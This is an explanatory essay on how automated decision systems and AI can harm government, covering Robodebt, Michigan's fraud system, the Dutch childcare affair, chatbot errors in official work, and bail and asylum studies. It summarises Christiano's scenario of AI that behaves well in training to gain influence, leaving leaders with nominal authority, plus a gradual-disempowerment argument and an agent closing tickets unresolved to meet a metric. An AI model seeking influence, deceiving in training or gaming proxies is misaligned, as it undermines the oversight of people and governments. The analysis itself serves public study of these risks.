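# How AI could worsen government: unintended results, instability and the transfer of state decisions to machines

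## What is being claimed, and how governments automate decisions

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision or supplies the recommendation on which an official bases one. Governments use these systems to decide who receives a benefit, whose tax return to inspect and which travellers may board a plane. American agencies began using computers to assist their decision makers in the 1970s, and by 2008 every US state had automated a significant part of its benefits administration, according to the legal scholar Danielle Citron in *Technological Due Process* (2008).

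Critics say that automating government decisions produces unintended results, meaning outcomes that the people who ordered a system did not want or foresee. They also say it can cause internal instability, meaning that a state becomes less able to keep order, act predictably and pass power on by accepted rules. Some say that enough automation could permanently end human control of government, which would be an existential catastrophe, a disaster on the scale of human extinction.

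An unintended result usually stays inside one programme. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts from averaged incomes, is a well-known example. Another is Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers put more than nine hundred incorrect rules between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law authorised. According to Citron, the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. Colorado slowly found and rewrote the faulty rules, while caseworkers entered fictitious data to get round the errors. Even at this scale, repair is only partial, because an agency can pay withheld benefits late but cannot give back a missed course of cancer treatment.

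Internal instability affects a whole state. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) describe two ways advanced AI could upset a free society. The state could grow strong enough to suppress its people, or it could lose authority to private groups with powerful AI of their own. States have recovered from coups and dictatorships, though often after many years and great harm. By contrast, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment*, the fullest statement of the claim about lost control, that the loss would be global and permanent.

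Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others. Colorado's errors show how code can distort a law, but officials corrected the code, which people could no longer do if they had lost control. The claim about lost control also doesn't depend on bad software. Kulveit and colleagues describe a possible government with less crime, less petty corruption and better services, in which citizens have less and less say. If machines decide better than officials do, governments have more reason to rely on them. Public debate tends to treat these claims as one. For example, Vahan Roth's opinion article for GIS Reports, *The many dangers of AI in state hands*, moves from mistaken welfare decisions to a future in which voting means nothing, without offering evidence that one leads to the other.

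### Fixed rules, statistical models, language models and agents

In a fixed-rule system, programmers write in advance the tests that the computer applies. American schools enrol many children for free or cheaper lunches this way. A program compares the names of pupils with the names of families who receive certain public benefits, and registers the children it finds on both lists. No official considers the individual child. Other fixed-rule programs apply a whole body of policy to the facts of a case, and their weak point is the translation of law into code. The rules for food stamps, which help poor households buy groceries, limit unemployed adults without children to three months of support, with six exceptions that refer to further exceptions. Citron points out that a programmer may be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

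Developers fit a statistical model to past records instead of giving it a rule of that kind. The model then gives each new case a score, usually an estimate of how likely some outcome is. The standard example is choosing whom to audit for tax, which the philosopher John Danaher uses in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). The software finds patterns associated with evasion in returns that inspectors have already checked, then ranks new returns by how well they fit those patterns. Some models combine so many factors that nobody can explain the reason for a score.

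Tax enforcement also shows why the difference matters to the people affected. The US tax authority runs a fixed-rule program that opens audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. According to Bullock and colleagues, the program targets those claims because the returns are simple enough for rules to handle. Rich people's finances are too complicated for that, so the limits of the software help determine who is audited.

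A language model is a statistical model too. Its developers train it on enormous amounts of text so that it can respond in ordinary language. Governments' everyday use of language models is in chatbots that answer questions from the public. The US government's inventory of its own AI uses, which began in 2023 and collected more than a thousand entries, includes various kinds of chatbots.

An older case from Colorado suggests that a chatbot can also make decisions, though this is less obvious. For two years the state's benefits website told people who needed emergency help to call a telephone line, where a recorded menu offered nine choices, none of them for food stamps or Medicaid. Citron argues that the menu in effect determined that no emergency help was available. A chatbot that wrongly tells someone not to bother applying has the same effect, and the person has no refusal to appeal.

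Unlike a chatbot, an AI agent carries out a task of several steps by itself, taking actions as well as giving answers. Bullock and colleagues imagine one doing the job of a policy analyst. It would send out separate sub-agents to read licensing regulations, check case law and contact outside parties for data, then combine their findings into a recommendation for a human administrator to approve or reject. In 2025 they found no agents in the federal inventory that handled varied and complex work alone. Governments have since become more ambitious. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has a programme for using AI across its administration.

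Agents also change when people can check the work. An official can read a chatbot's answer before relying on it, but an agent acts across several computer systems without review at each step. According to *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026), somebody must therefore answer for a long series of actions rather than for one decision at a time.

The type of software does not by itself determine how involved people are. Danaher applies terms from the debate over military drones to tax enforcement. With a human "in the loop", the system picks audit targets only when an official asks it to. With a human "on the loop", it sorts through the data continuously and issues recommendations, or even court summonses, which officials can decline to carry out. With the human "out of the loop", the system does everything itself. The lunch program is close to this last category,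 although its technology is the simplest.

### Principals and agents

To delegate is to give a person, body or machine the power to decide on one's behalf. Economists and political scientists analyse delegation as a relation between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. "Agent" is broader here than in the phrase "AI agent" and can mean a civil servant, a contractor or a school-lunch program.

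Delegation creates costs because the agent may want something different from the principal, or know something the principal does not. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes its account of these costs from the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who set it out in 1976. The principal spends money monitoring the agent, and the agent spends money assuring the principal of its good conduct. The "residual loss" is the value lost because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made.

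Representative government is a chain of such relations. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies* (Strøm, Müller and Bergman, 2003) traces this chain in 17 West European countries. Voters delegate to members of parliament, parliament to a prime minister and cabinet, the cabinet to its own members, and ministers to civil servants. An automated decision system adds a link at the end farthest from the voter, and that link often includes a company. Outside vendors and standardised tools limit what agencies can do, which *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) counts as a reduction in the principal's effective control, the practical power to determine what happens.

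It is an open question whether a machine makes a better agent than an official. Officials may want an easier life or a bigger department, which is the classical motive for straying from their instructions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* takes the view that software has no interests of its own and so lacks this motive. Bullock and colleagues list a reduction in principal–agent problems among the possible gains from advanced AI, because such systems could convey a legislature's wishes to agencies without distorting them.

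A machine can fail to do what people intended even if it has no motive of its own. Nobody can specify an objective completely, and software pursues the objective as written. An AI agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them without resolving them. It may also act on information that its principal never sees and would have rejected. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but that this is likely to change once agents act for many people and organisations whose aims are unknown.

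### From due process to disempowerment

The worry began in administrative law. In 2008 Citron observed that computers, which had once helped officials apply rules, had become "the primary decision makers". American law entitles people to notice and a hearing when an agency acts against them, and it usually gives the public a say before an agency makes a general rule. A programmer who alters a rule while coding it makes new policy, which the system then applies to thousands of people without either protection. Citron proposed better procedures, but by 2021 she was questioning the legitimacy of the agencies themselves. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) argue that expertise and nimbleness justify giving agencies power, and that an agency gives up both when it automates badly. They want agencies to adopt the technology only where it strengthens those qualities.

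Danaher moved the question from law to political philosophy. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit the ways people can take part in public decisions. He does not mean computers seizing power. He argues that a legitimate procedure must allow people to participate in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by narrowing the scope for both. He rejects the reply that people need only know a system's general purpose, such as picking out likely tax evaders. In his view, a state that coerces its citizens owes them a chance to examine the factors it uses. He also grants that algorithms predict better than human experts in some fields and might reduce bias, so he doubts that blocking them would be right.

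Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) turned the discussion to control itself. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, starts from proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for what people care about, such as reported crime for crime. Machine learning makes it far easier to improve the proxy than the thing it stands for, and a police force under pressure to lower reported crime could end up hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. States that slowed their use of AI would fall behind economically and militarily. At first, Christiano writes, this would look much like ordinary lobbying or the familiar principal–agent problems of human institutions.

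The second half of Christiano's essay adds the more contested idea that training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, since behaving well during training is a good way to gain it. Leaders could then discover that they have only nominal authority over automated bureaucracies and armies, perhaps when a general gives an order and nothing happens. Christiano offers this as a scenario and says he does not know how often such systems would arise.

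Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not require any AI system to seek power or disobey. Each system can do what its operator asks while the government drifts away from what people want, because the state no longer depends on those people. This makes the argument harder to answer with better-behaved software, and it means that the argument's claims about how states work are what need to be proven.

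### The existential argument in five premises

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims about the economy, culture and the state. Applied to government alone, the argument has five premises.

1. States answer to their people partly because they need them, as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials.
2. AI can remove that need by doing the work that people now do.
3. Competition between states and the cost of human labour push governments to hand decisions over to machines.
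4. Existing safeguards, such as elections, courts and officials who check the machines, do not correct the drift.
5. The loss of human control becomes permanent.

The conclusion depends on every premise. If premise 4 is false, voters, judges or officials notice the drift and reverse it. If only premise 5 is false, people live under governments they do not control, possibly for generations, and later recover. The premises also require different kinds of evidence. Historians and political scientists can test premise 1, and in part premise 3, against the record of existing states. Premises 2 and 4 are largely forecasts about what AI will be able to do and how institutions will respond. No past case can establish premise 5.

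## Unintended results of automated government decisions

An unintended result is an outcome that lawmakers did not want, produced by software that works as designed. If a legislature cuts a benefit and poor households lose money, the harm is intended, because the software that applies the cut has done what lawmakers wanted. If software fails to do what its specification requires, the fault is a malfunction. Australia's Robodebt scheme had malfunctions, such as a website that sometimes deleted income people had declared and a failure to match employers' names that caused some earnings to be counted twice. Even if engineers had fixed these faults, the scheme would still have demanded money that people did not owe, because its central calculation worked as designed.

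Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) point out in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that a system may not have a good overall effect even when all its components behave well, so people have to judge that effect against the purpose of the whole system. In a welfare agency, the components include the letters it sends, the staff who answer the telephone and the tribunals that hear appeals.

Officials' intentions can also change while a system is running. If they learn that a program is wronging people and keep it going, they have accepted the result, which was unintended only at first.

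Inquiries into three welfare systems, in Australia, the United States and the Netherlands, point to four mechanisms behind such results:

- A proxy replaces the question that the law asks.
- The burden of proof moves from the government to the citizen.
- One rule applies to everyone at once, so a mistake in the rule is repeated in every case it touches.
- Complaints do not reach anyone who could stop the system.

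### Robodebt and the averaging of income

Under Australian law, the amount of a welfare payment depends on what a person earned in each fortnight, so someone who earns little or nothing in a fortnight gets help for that fortnight. Robodebt, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, used an average in place of these earnings. As Justice Jonathan Beach described it in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Department of Human Services took a person's pay from tax records, divided it evenly across a longer period, often a whole year, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher and the person did not explain the difference, the department demanded money back.

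A simplified example with invented rates shows the error. A person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and earns nothing for the next 13. While out of work, the person rightly claims the full benefit of A$600 a fortnight. Averaging spreads the year's earnings of A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, giving A$1,000 for each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight, an income of A$1,000 reduces it by 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425.

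| Invented example, per fortnight | Actual income | Averaged income | Benefit due on actual income | Benefit due on averaged income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$175 |
| 13 fortnights out of work | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$600 | A$175 |

The department would conclude that it had overpaid this person by A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights out of work, or A$5,525 in all, although the person owes nothing. Applied to the fortnights of full-time work, the same average would entitle the person to A$175 a fortnight, but the department used the scheme only to find debts.

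Noel Cressie, a statistician, explains the fault in Robodebt's income averaging with Jensen's inequality, a theorem about averages. Benefits are reduced only once income passes a threshold, so applying the formula to average income can give a different answer from applying it to each fortnight separately. The result can be too high or too low. For example, someone might stay on benefit all year, earning nothing in 13 fortnights and A$300 in each of the other 13. At hypothetical rates, the correct payments are A$600 for each fortnight without earnings and A$525 for each of the others. The person's average income of A$150 would not reduce the benefit, so averaging would show that the government had underpaid them by A$975 over the year. Cressie concludes that Robodebt should have generated credits as well as debts.

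Averaging gives the right answer for people whose pay never changes, but few people on benefits have steady pay. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation, gives figures from an expert who analysed the government's data for the public inquiry into the scheme. Among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment payment had a stable income over the year. Deanna Amato, who later brought the test case against the scheme, had worked full time for half a year and then stopped to study, much like the person in the example.

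### How the scheme spread and why it lasted

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, compared the scheme with earlier practice in its overview, reprinted by the law blog barnoldlaw in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The department had matched its records against tax data for years, but before Robodebt it treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if the discrepancy was still unresolved, required the employer to provide details. Under Robodebt, the person had to produce evidence against the tax figure or accept a debt, sometimes with a 10% penalty.

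Many people could not do this. The department asked about work up to five years earlier, although its website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Former claimants had moved house and never saw the letters. Others confirmed online that the annual figure was correct, without any warning that the department would average it.

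The department had evidence of what would happen from pilots in 2015, in which only about 40% of people made contact. According to the commission's findings in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, this implied that 60% of the planned reviews would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system (99,404 people) had debts calculated by averaging, a higher share than the pilots had implied.

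Scale made the error far more damaging. Officers had previously reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 letters a week. It planned to review 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, assuming they contained a great deal of unpaid debt. The commission thought the earlier reviews had probably already found most of the money.

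In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. Frontline staff later reported wrong debts, but managers left their concerns out of briefings to the minister. By the end of May 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved the first settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) and observed that the government had neither followed these decisions nor brought an appeal that would have let a court settle the question.

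The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, came close to stopping the scheme in 2017. Officials at the Department of Social Services gave the Ombudsman a false account of why the 2014 legal advice no longer applied, and in April the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating lawfully. The scheme continued for another two and a half years. In the preface to the commission's report, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes called it "disheartening" that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and other checks had failed to hinder the scheme.

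In November 2019 the government conceded in Amato's case that a debt calculated by averaging was invalid. By then it had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It cancelled the debts and refunded the money. A settlement of A$112 million followed in 2021. In June 2026 Justice Beach approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. Some of the compensation is for people who developed a psychiatric illness after a debt contributed to the death of someone close to them. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, whereas the government had expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

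It is unclear when the harm stopped being unintended. In 2021 Justice Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and he preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then published thousands more documents. After reading its findings, Justice Beach thought the case that officials had knowingly or recklessly acted unlawfully was stronger for the period from 2017 onwards, though the settlement meant that no court tried the question. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people. It found that one official had intentionally misled the civil servants drafting the Cabinet proposal and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to Cabinet as a minister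 and later became prime minister. It referred nobody for prosecution because the admissible evidence was too weak.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

Michigan also averaged people's wages, but it used the result to accuse them of fraud. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the program looked for claimants whose information did not match their employer's. It could then issue a finding of fraud without anyone examining the case. In 2014 the agency recorded more than 26,000 cases of fraud, over five times the yearly average.

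Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and a mismatch between two records is weak evidence of it. When an employer reported that a laid-off worker had quit, the system treated the employer's report as correct, according to lawsuits described in Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. The agency also spread a worker's wages evenly over a quarter and treated the result as evidence that the person had been working while claiming benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice.

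The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, so a person accused of wrongly receiving US$10,000 faced a bill of US$50,000 before interest. The system reopened cases from as far back as 2007, and Government Technology reports that the original documents were often no longer available. The state's auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), this prevented them from appealing in time.

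Published error rates for MiDAS differ because they cover different sets of cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports the best-known rate, 93%, from a state review of some of the 53,633 cases that the system flagged. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had checked 14,454 of these and overturned 47.5%. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of those reversals.

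A reversal meant the agency could not support its accusation of fraud. The claimant might still have been overpaid, and the agency gave the absence of any overpayment as the reason for only 5% of the reversals in the group that staff had handled. Even so, the state had imposed fraud penalties on thousands of people without adequate evidence.

In August 2015 the agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone. Two years later it announced the results of a wider review of more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed a fraud penalty. It reversed about 44,000 of them and refunded US$20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). In 2022 the state agreed to pay another US$20 million to settle a class action.

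### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch childcare benefits affair involved a statistical model, but much of the harm came from a strict reading of the law. Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs, and they pay the rest themselves. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and settles the account later. For years, if parents could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the whole benefit for the year. A family that had underpaid a childminder by a few hundred euros could owe tens of thousands.

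From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which benefit claims to check. The model gave each claim a risk score based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) found that the officials who reviewed high-scoring claims received no explanation of the scores. The Dutch data protection authority had concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory.

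When officials suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they could also stop the benefits of all its customers. They assumed that 80% of these parents were fraudulent. The parents then had to prove their innocence, often without knowing which document was missing. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in one such investigation and called for compensation. That year, a lawyer at the tax authority advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but managers did not follow the advice.

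Appeals did little to help, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"). It found that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it criticised parliament and the courts as well as ministers. The government resigned in January 2021. Estimates at the time put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government promised each at least €30,000. The number of recognised victims later passed 30,000.

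The affair has no single error rate comparable to Michigan's. The model influenced whom officials investigated, but people chose which groups to investigate, and legislators and judges determined the consequences of a small mistake. Even a perfectly accurate model would have sent families who had made minor errors into a process that could ruin them.

### Language models in government work

Robodebt and MiDAS misapplied rules to accurate records. Language models can also introduce false information, often in fluent prose that gives a reader no reason to doubt it. The documented cases of this from 2025 and 2026 are smaller than the welfare scandals, and most involve material that officials used to make decisions.

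ProPublica reported in June 2025 that an engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency, the US government's cost-cutting team, had used a language model to recommend which Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. The program read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract as a proxy for the whole, much as average income had been used as a proxy for actual income. It valued more than a thousand contracts at US$34 million each, although some were worth as little as US$35,000. It marked more than 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation, and the department had cancelled at least two dozen of those by the time of the report.

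In a second case, Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the automated system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the review in 2025, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a judge in Deanna Amato's case against Robodebt. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a language model and refunded part of its fee. The department said the recommendations were unaffected.

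Police in Britain unknowingly included false information from a chatbot in their evidence for a public-safety decision. Local authorities barred supporters of the visiting team, Maccabi Tel Aviv, from a football match in Birmingham in November 2025. West Midlands Police had supplied intelligence that mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. In January 2026 the chief constable told a parliamentary committee that the error had come from Microsoft Copilot. He had previously told members of parliament that the force did not use AI. The police inspectorate found other inaccuracies in the force's evidence and concluded that officers had looked for material to support a ban they already favoured.

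These cases show that false output from language models has reached people making government decisions, but they don't show how often this happens. Outsiders found the errors by checking documents against facts they could look up, and they are less likely to find a wrong summary of a private citizen's file.

### Were these failures of automation?

One objection is that the welfare scandals were political choices carried out with simple arithmetic, and so reveal little about AI. There is good evidence for this. Australian ministers wanted savings and talked of a crackdown on welfare cheats, and officials concealed the legal problem. The 2015 trials of Robodebt already raised debts from unconfirmed tax data, although staff did the work that a website later took over. In Michigan, nearly half of the accusations that the agency checked were wrong even when staff had taken part.

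Michigan's finances also suggest that the people in charge had little reason to look for false fraud accusations. The state had cut spending by US$3 billion between 2009 and 2011, and its unemployment agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion in 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Starting in 2011, a fund financed mostly by fraud fines grew from US$3.1 million to US$155 million, according to a Guardian report copied in the AI Incident Database. Steve Gray, a lawyer for claimants who later ran the agency, told Bridge Michigan that the state's low rate of benefit payments "was baked into the system". None of this proves that anyone wanted false accusations.

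The objection is right about where the errors came from, but automation made an unlawful policy cheap enough to apply to hundreds of thousands of people. The Royal Commission found that Robodebt's predicted savings depended on removing staff from most cases. Officers following the old procedure could investigate about 20,000 files a year, while the automated scheme sent that many letters every week. Automation also removed the officer who might have telephoned an employer and discovered there was no debt.

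The objection is stronger when applied to the accuracy of current AI. Robodebt could not read a payslip or detect that someone had left a job to become a student. A capable language model can do both, and might have prevented many of the false debts. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) treat Robodebt as a warning about AI agents because it caused large-scale harm without adequate legal control. Their argument is about who is responsible when a system causes harm, and it does not depend on agents making the same kind of mistake.

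Better automated systems might fail less often but also less visibly. Robodebt's errors were crude and all alike. Anyone with a full set of payslips could redo the calculation, and by the end of 2016 so many people had the same complaint that newspapers covered it widely. A model that weighed hundreds of factors could wrong far fewer people, but each of them might have no calculation to check and nobody else with the same complaint. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) finds fewer publicly visible AI failures in states with greater capacity and more digital administration, but those states may simply have had fewer failures.

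Michigan's 2017 review of 62,000 cases is more direct evidence that errors can stay hidden. The people in those cases had not appealed, so an agency that judged its system by the number of appeals would have counted them all as correct. Michigan found the 44,000 wrong decisions only by going back through the files.

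## Automated decisions compared with those of human officials

The failures in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands do not show that officials working without software would have done better. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Lai argue that government already runs on algorithms, because people also follow procedures when they decide, both individually and together in legislatures, courts and agencies. Critics call digital algorithms complex, inscrutable and prone to bias, but Coglianese and Lai reply that human ones are arguably more complex and easier to abuse.

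Coglianese and Lai therefore want governments to compare a proposed system with the process it would replace, not with a perfect one. They advise officials to decide case by case rather than automate everything, asking whether a task meets the basic conditions for machine learning and whether the software would demonstrably improve on current practice.

Refusing to automate can also hurt people, because a long wait for benefits can harm someone with no income as much as a wrongful refusal. During the Covid-19 pandemic, unemployment offices across the United States were overwhelmed by claims. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the main bottleneck as fact-finding, such as establishing why someone had left a job. The law is so complicated that staff take years to learn it. One claims processor in California still referred questions to senior colleagues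 because he had "only been here 17 years".

Unlike some officials, software also can't take bribes, although a corrupt official may still be able to change the data it relies on.

### Inconsistency in asylum rulings

The outcome of an American asylum case can depend heavily on who decides it. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed decisions from all four levels of the asylum system, including 133,000 by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In Miami's immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68%.

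Clerks assigned the cases at random, so differences between applicants are unlikely to explain such large gaps. The judge's gender and previous career affected decisions, as did the quality of the applicant's lawyer.

These measures of disagreement also imply a minimum number of mistakes, if every case has one right answer and the two Miami judges saw similar applicants. Given the same 100 cases, the first judge would grant asylum in 5 and the second in 88, so they would disagree about at least 83. One of them must be wrong in each of those cases, so at least 83 of their 200 decisions would be mistakes.

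Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended more training and stronger, more independent appeals. They rejected quotas and did not propose software. The immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky warned against drastic responses and thought that people sometimes have to live with inconsistency, according to WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*. A single automated system would remove that inconsistency, but consistency is valuable only if the standard is good, and a system that refused everyone would also be consistent.

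### Bail decisions and the selective labels problem

Asylum records do not show who was right, because nobody can observe what would have happened to most of the people refused. Bail decisions are a better test, because a judge predicts whether a defendant will return for trial, and that prediction can be checked for defendants who are released.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a statistical model to predict each defendant's risk from details such as age, criminal record and current charge. They then simulated a policy of jailing the defendants with the highest predicted risk first.

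According to the simulation, the policy could have reduced the crime rate, measured mainly by missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without any increase in crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in their review of this research, *Man and Machine*, add that the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

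The study also suggests why the judges did worse. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, so high-risk defendants arrested for minor offenses often went free. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, did better than they did, so some of the possible gain came from applying the judges' own habits more consistently.

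All such simulations face the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines whose outcome anyone can observe. A court can learn whether defendants will come back only by releasing them. The Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, gives the example of a lender who cannot know whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases 80 of them, and 8 miss their court dates. The judge jails the other 20 because of something they said in the courtroom. A program that reads only the records would give all 100 a risk of 10% and might release everyone. A researcher who assumed that the jailed defendants resembled the released ones would expect 2 more missed court dates. If the judge was right and half of the 20 would have missed theirs, there would be 10 more. Nobody can tell from the court's records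 which estimate is correct, because all 20 were in jail.

Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by using the random assignment of cases to judges. Strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants, so the behavior of people released by lenient judges showed how similar people jailed by strict judges would have behaved. The researchers had no such evidence for defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so they tried a range of assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved.

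Later work supports a narrower conclusion. Using the same data, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated in 2024 that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Replacing judges with an algorithm only where they made such mistakes improved the results. Replacing them in every case improved the results only under some assumptions about what bail policy should achieve, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain.

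In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge was estimated to have made better bail decisions than software would have made alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases, in a random half of which the judge received a computer-generated risk assessment. The assessment alone would have done worse largely because it recommended cash bail for more people who would not have misbehaved. A language model acting alone also did worse than the judge. The software never decided bail alone during the trial, so the researchers had to calculate a range of possible results from the judge's decisions.

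The results in New York and Wisconsin may differ because the tools were different. The New York model learned complicated patterns from a very large set of local cases, whereas the Wisconsin assessment used a fixed formula to combine a few facts about age and criminal history. Neither result shows that algorithms in general predict better or worse than judges.

### Language models as judges and caseworkers

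Researchers have recently tested whether language models can apply the law. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. A driver had badly injured his passenger, and a court had valued the passenger's pain and suffering at US$750,000. Kansas capped compensation for this at US$250,000 and Nebraska had no cap, so the judge had to decide which state's law applied.

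The experiment had eight versions. In half of them, a firm rule required the judge to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In the others, a looser standard pointed to the law of the state where both people lived. The versions also differed in where the accident happened and whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic. The human judges chose the legally correct state's law 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. GPT-5 chose it in all 200 runs, and so did Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

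The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks, which may have lowered their score. Some of their apparent errors may have been deliberate. Only 31% of them applied the Kansas limit, although the law required it in 46% of their cases. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges thought it unjust to deny a seriously injured woman full compensation. The looser standard arguably allowed them to award it. Posner and Saran leave open whether GPT-5's strictness makes it a better or worse judge.

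Posner and Saran found the same strictness in an older model, GPT-4o. For *Judge AI* (2026), they gave the model a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had already decided. The judges were more likely to favour a remorseful defendant than one who had mocked the court, although remorse had no legal relevance to the appeal. The model ignored the defendant's character and followed precedent, as law students had done in the same experiment.

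How strictly a model applies rules could depend on its instructions, since developers can tell it to consider fairness. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested this in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, comparing three language models with laypeople and legal professionals. People balanced the legal rule against the justice of the case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. They were also much more consistent than people.

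Researchers sometimes treat that consistency as evidence of accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared three models with 123 retired judges who sentenced offenders in two fictional cases. All the models came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges typically did. The study used that average as its benchmark because nobody knows the correct sentence. But if judges as a group are too harsh, a model that reproduces their average will be too harsh every time.

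Files in benefits offices are often incomplete. Working with Colorado's labour department, Afane and colleagues wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits and omitted a crucial fact from more than half of them. When the facts were complete, four AI systems answered correctly 84% to 90% of the time. When a crucial fact was missing, they identified the gap in only 15% of cases on average and gave a decision in the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused benefits in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a fact that would disqualify the claimant.

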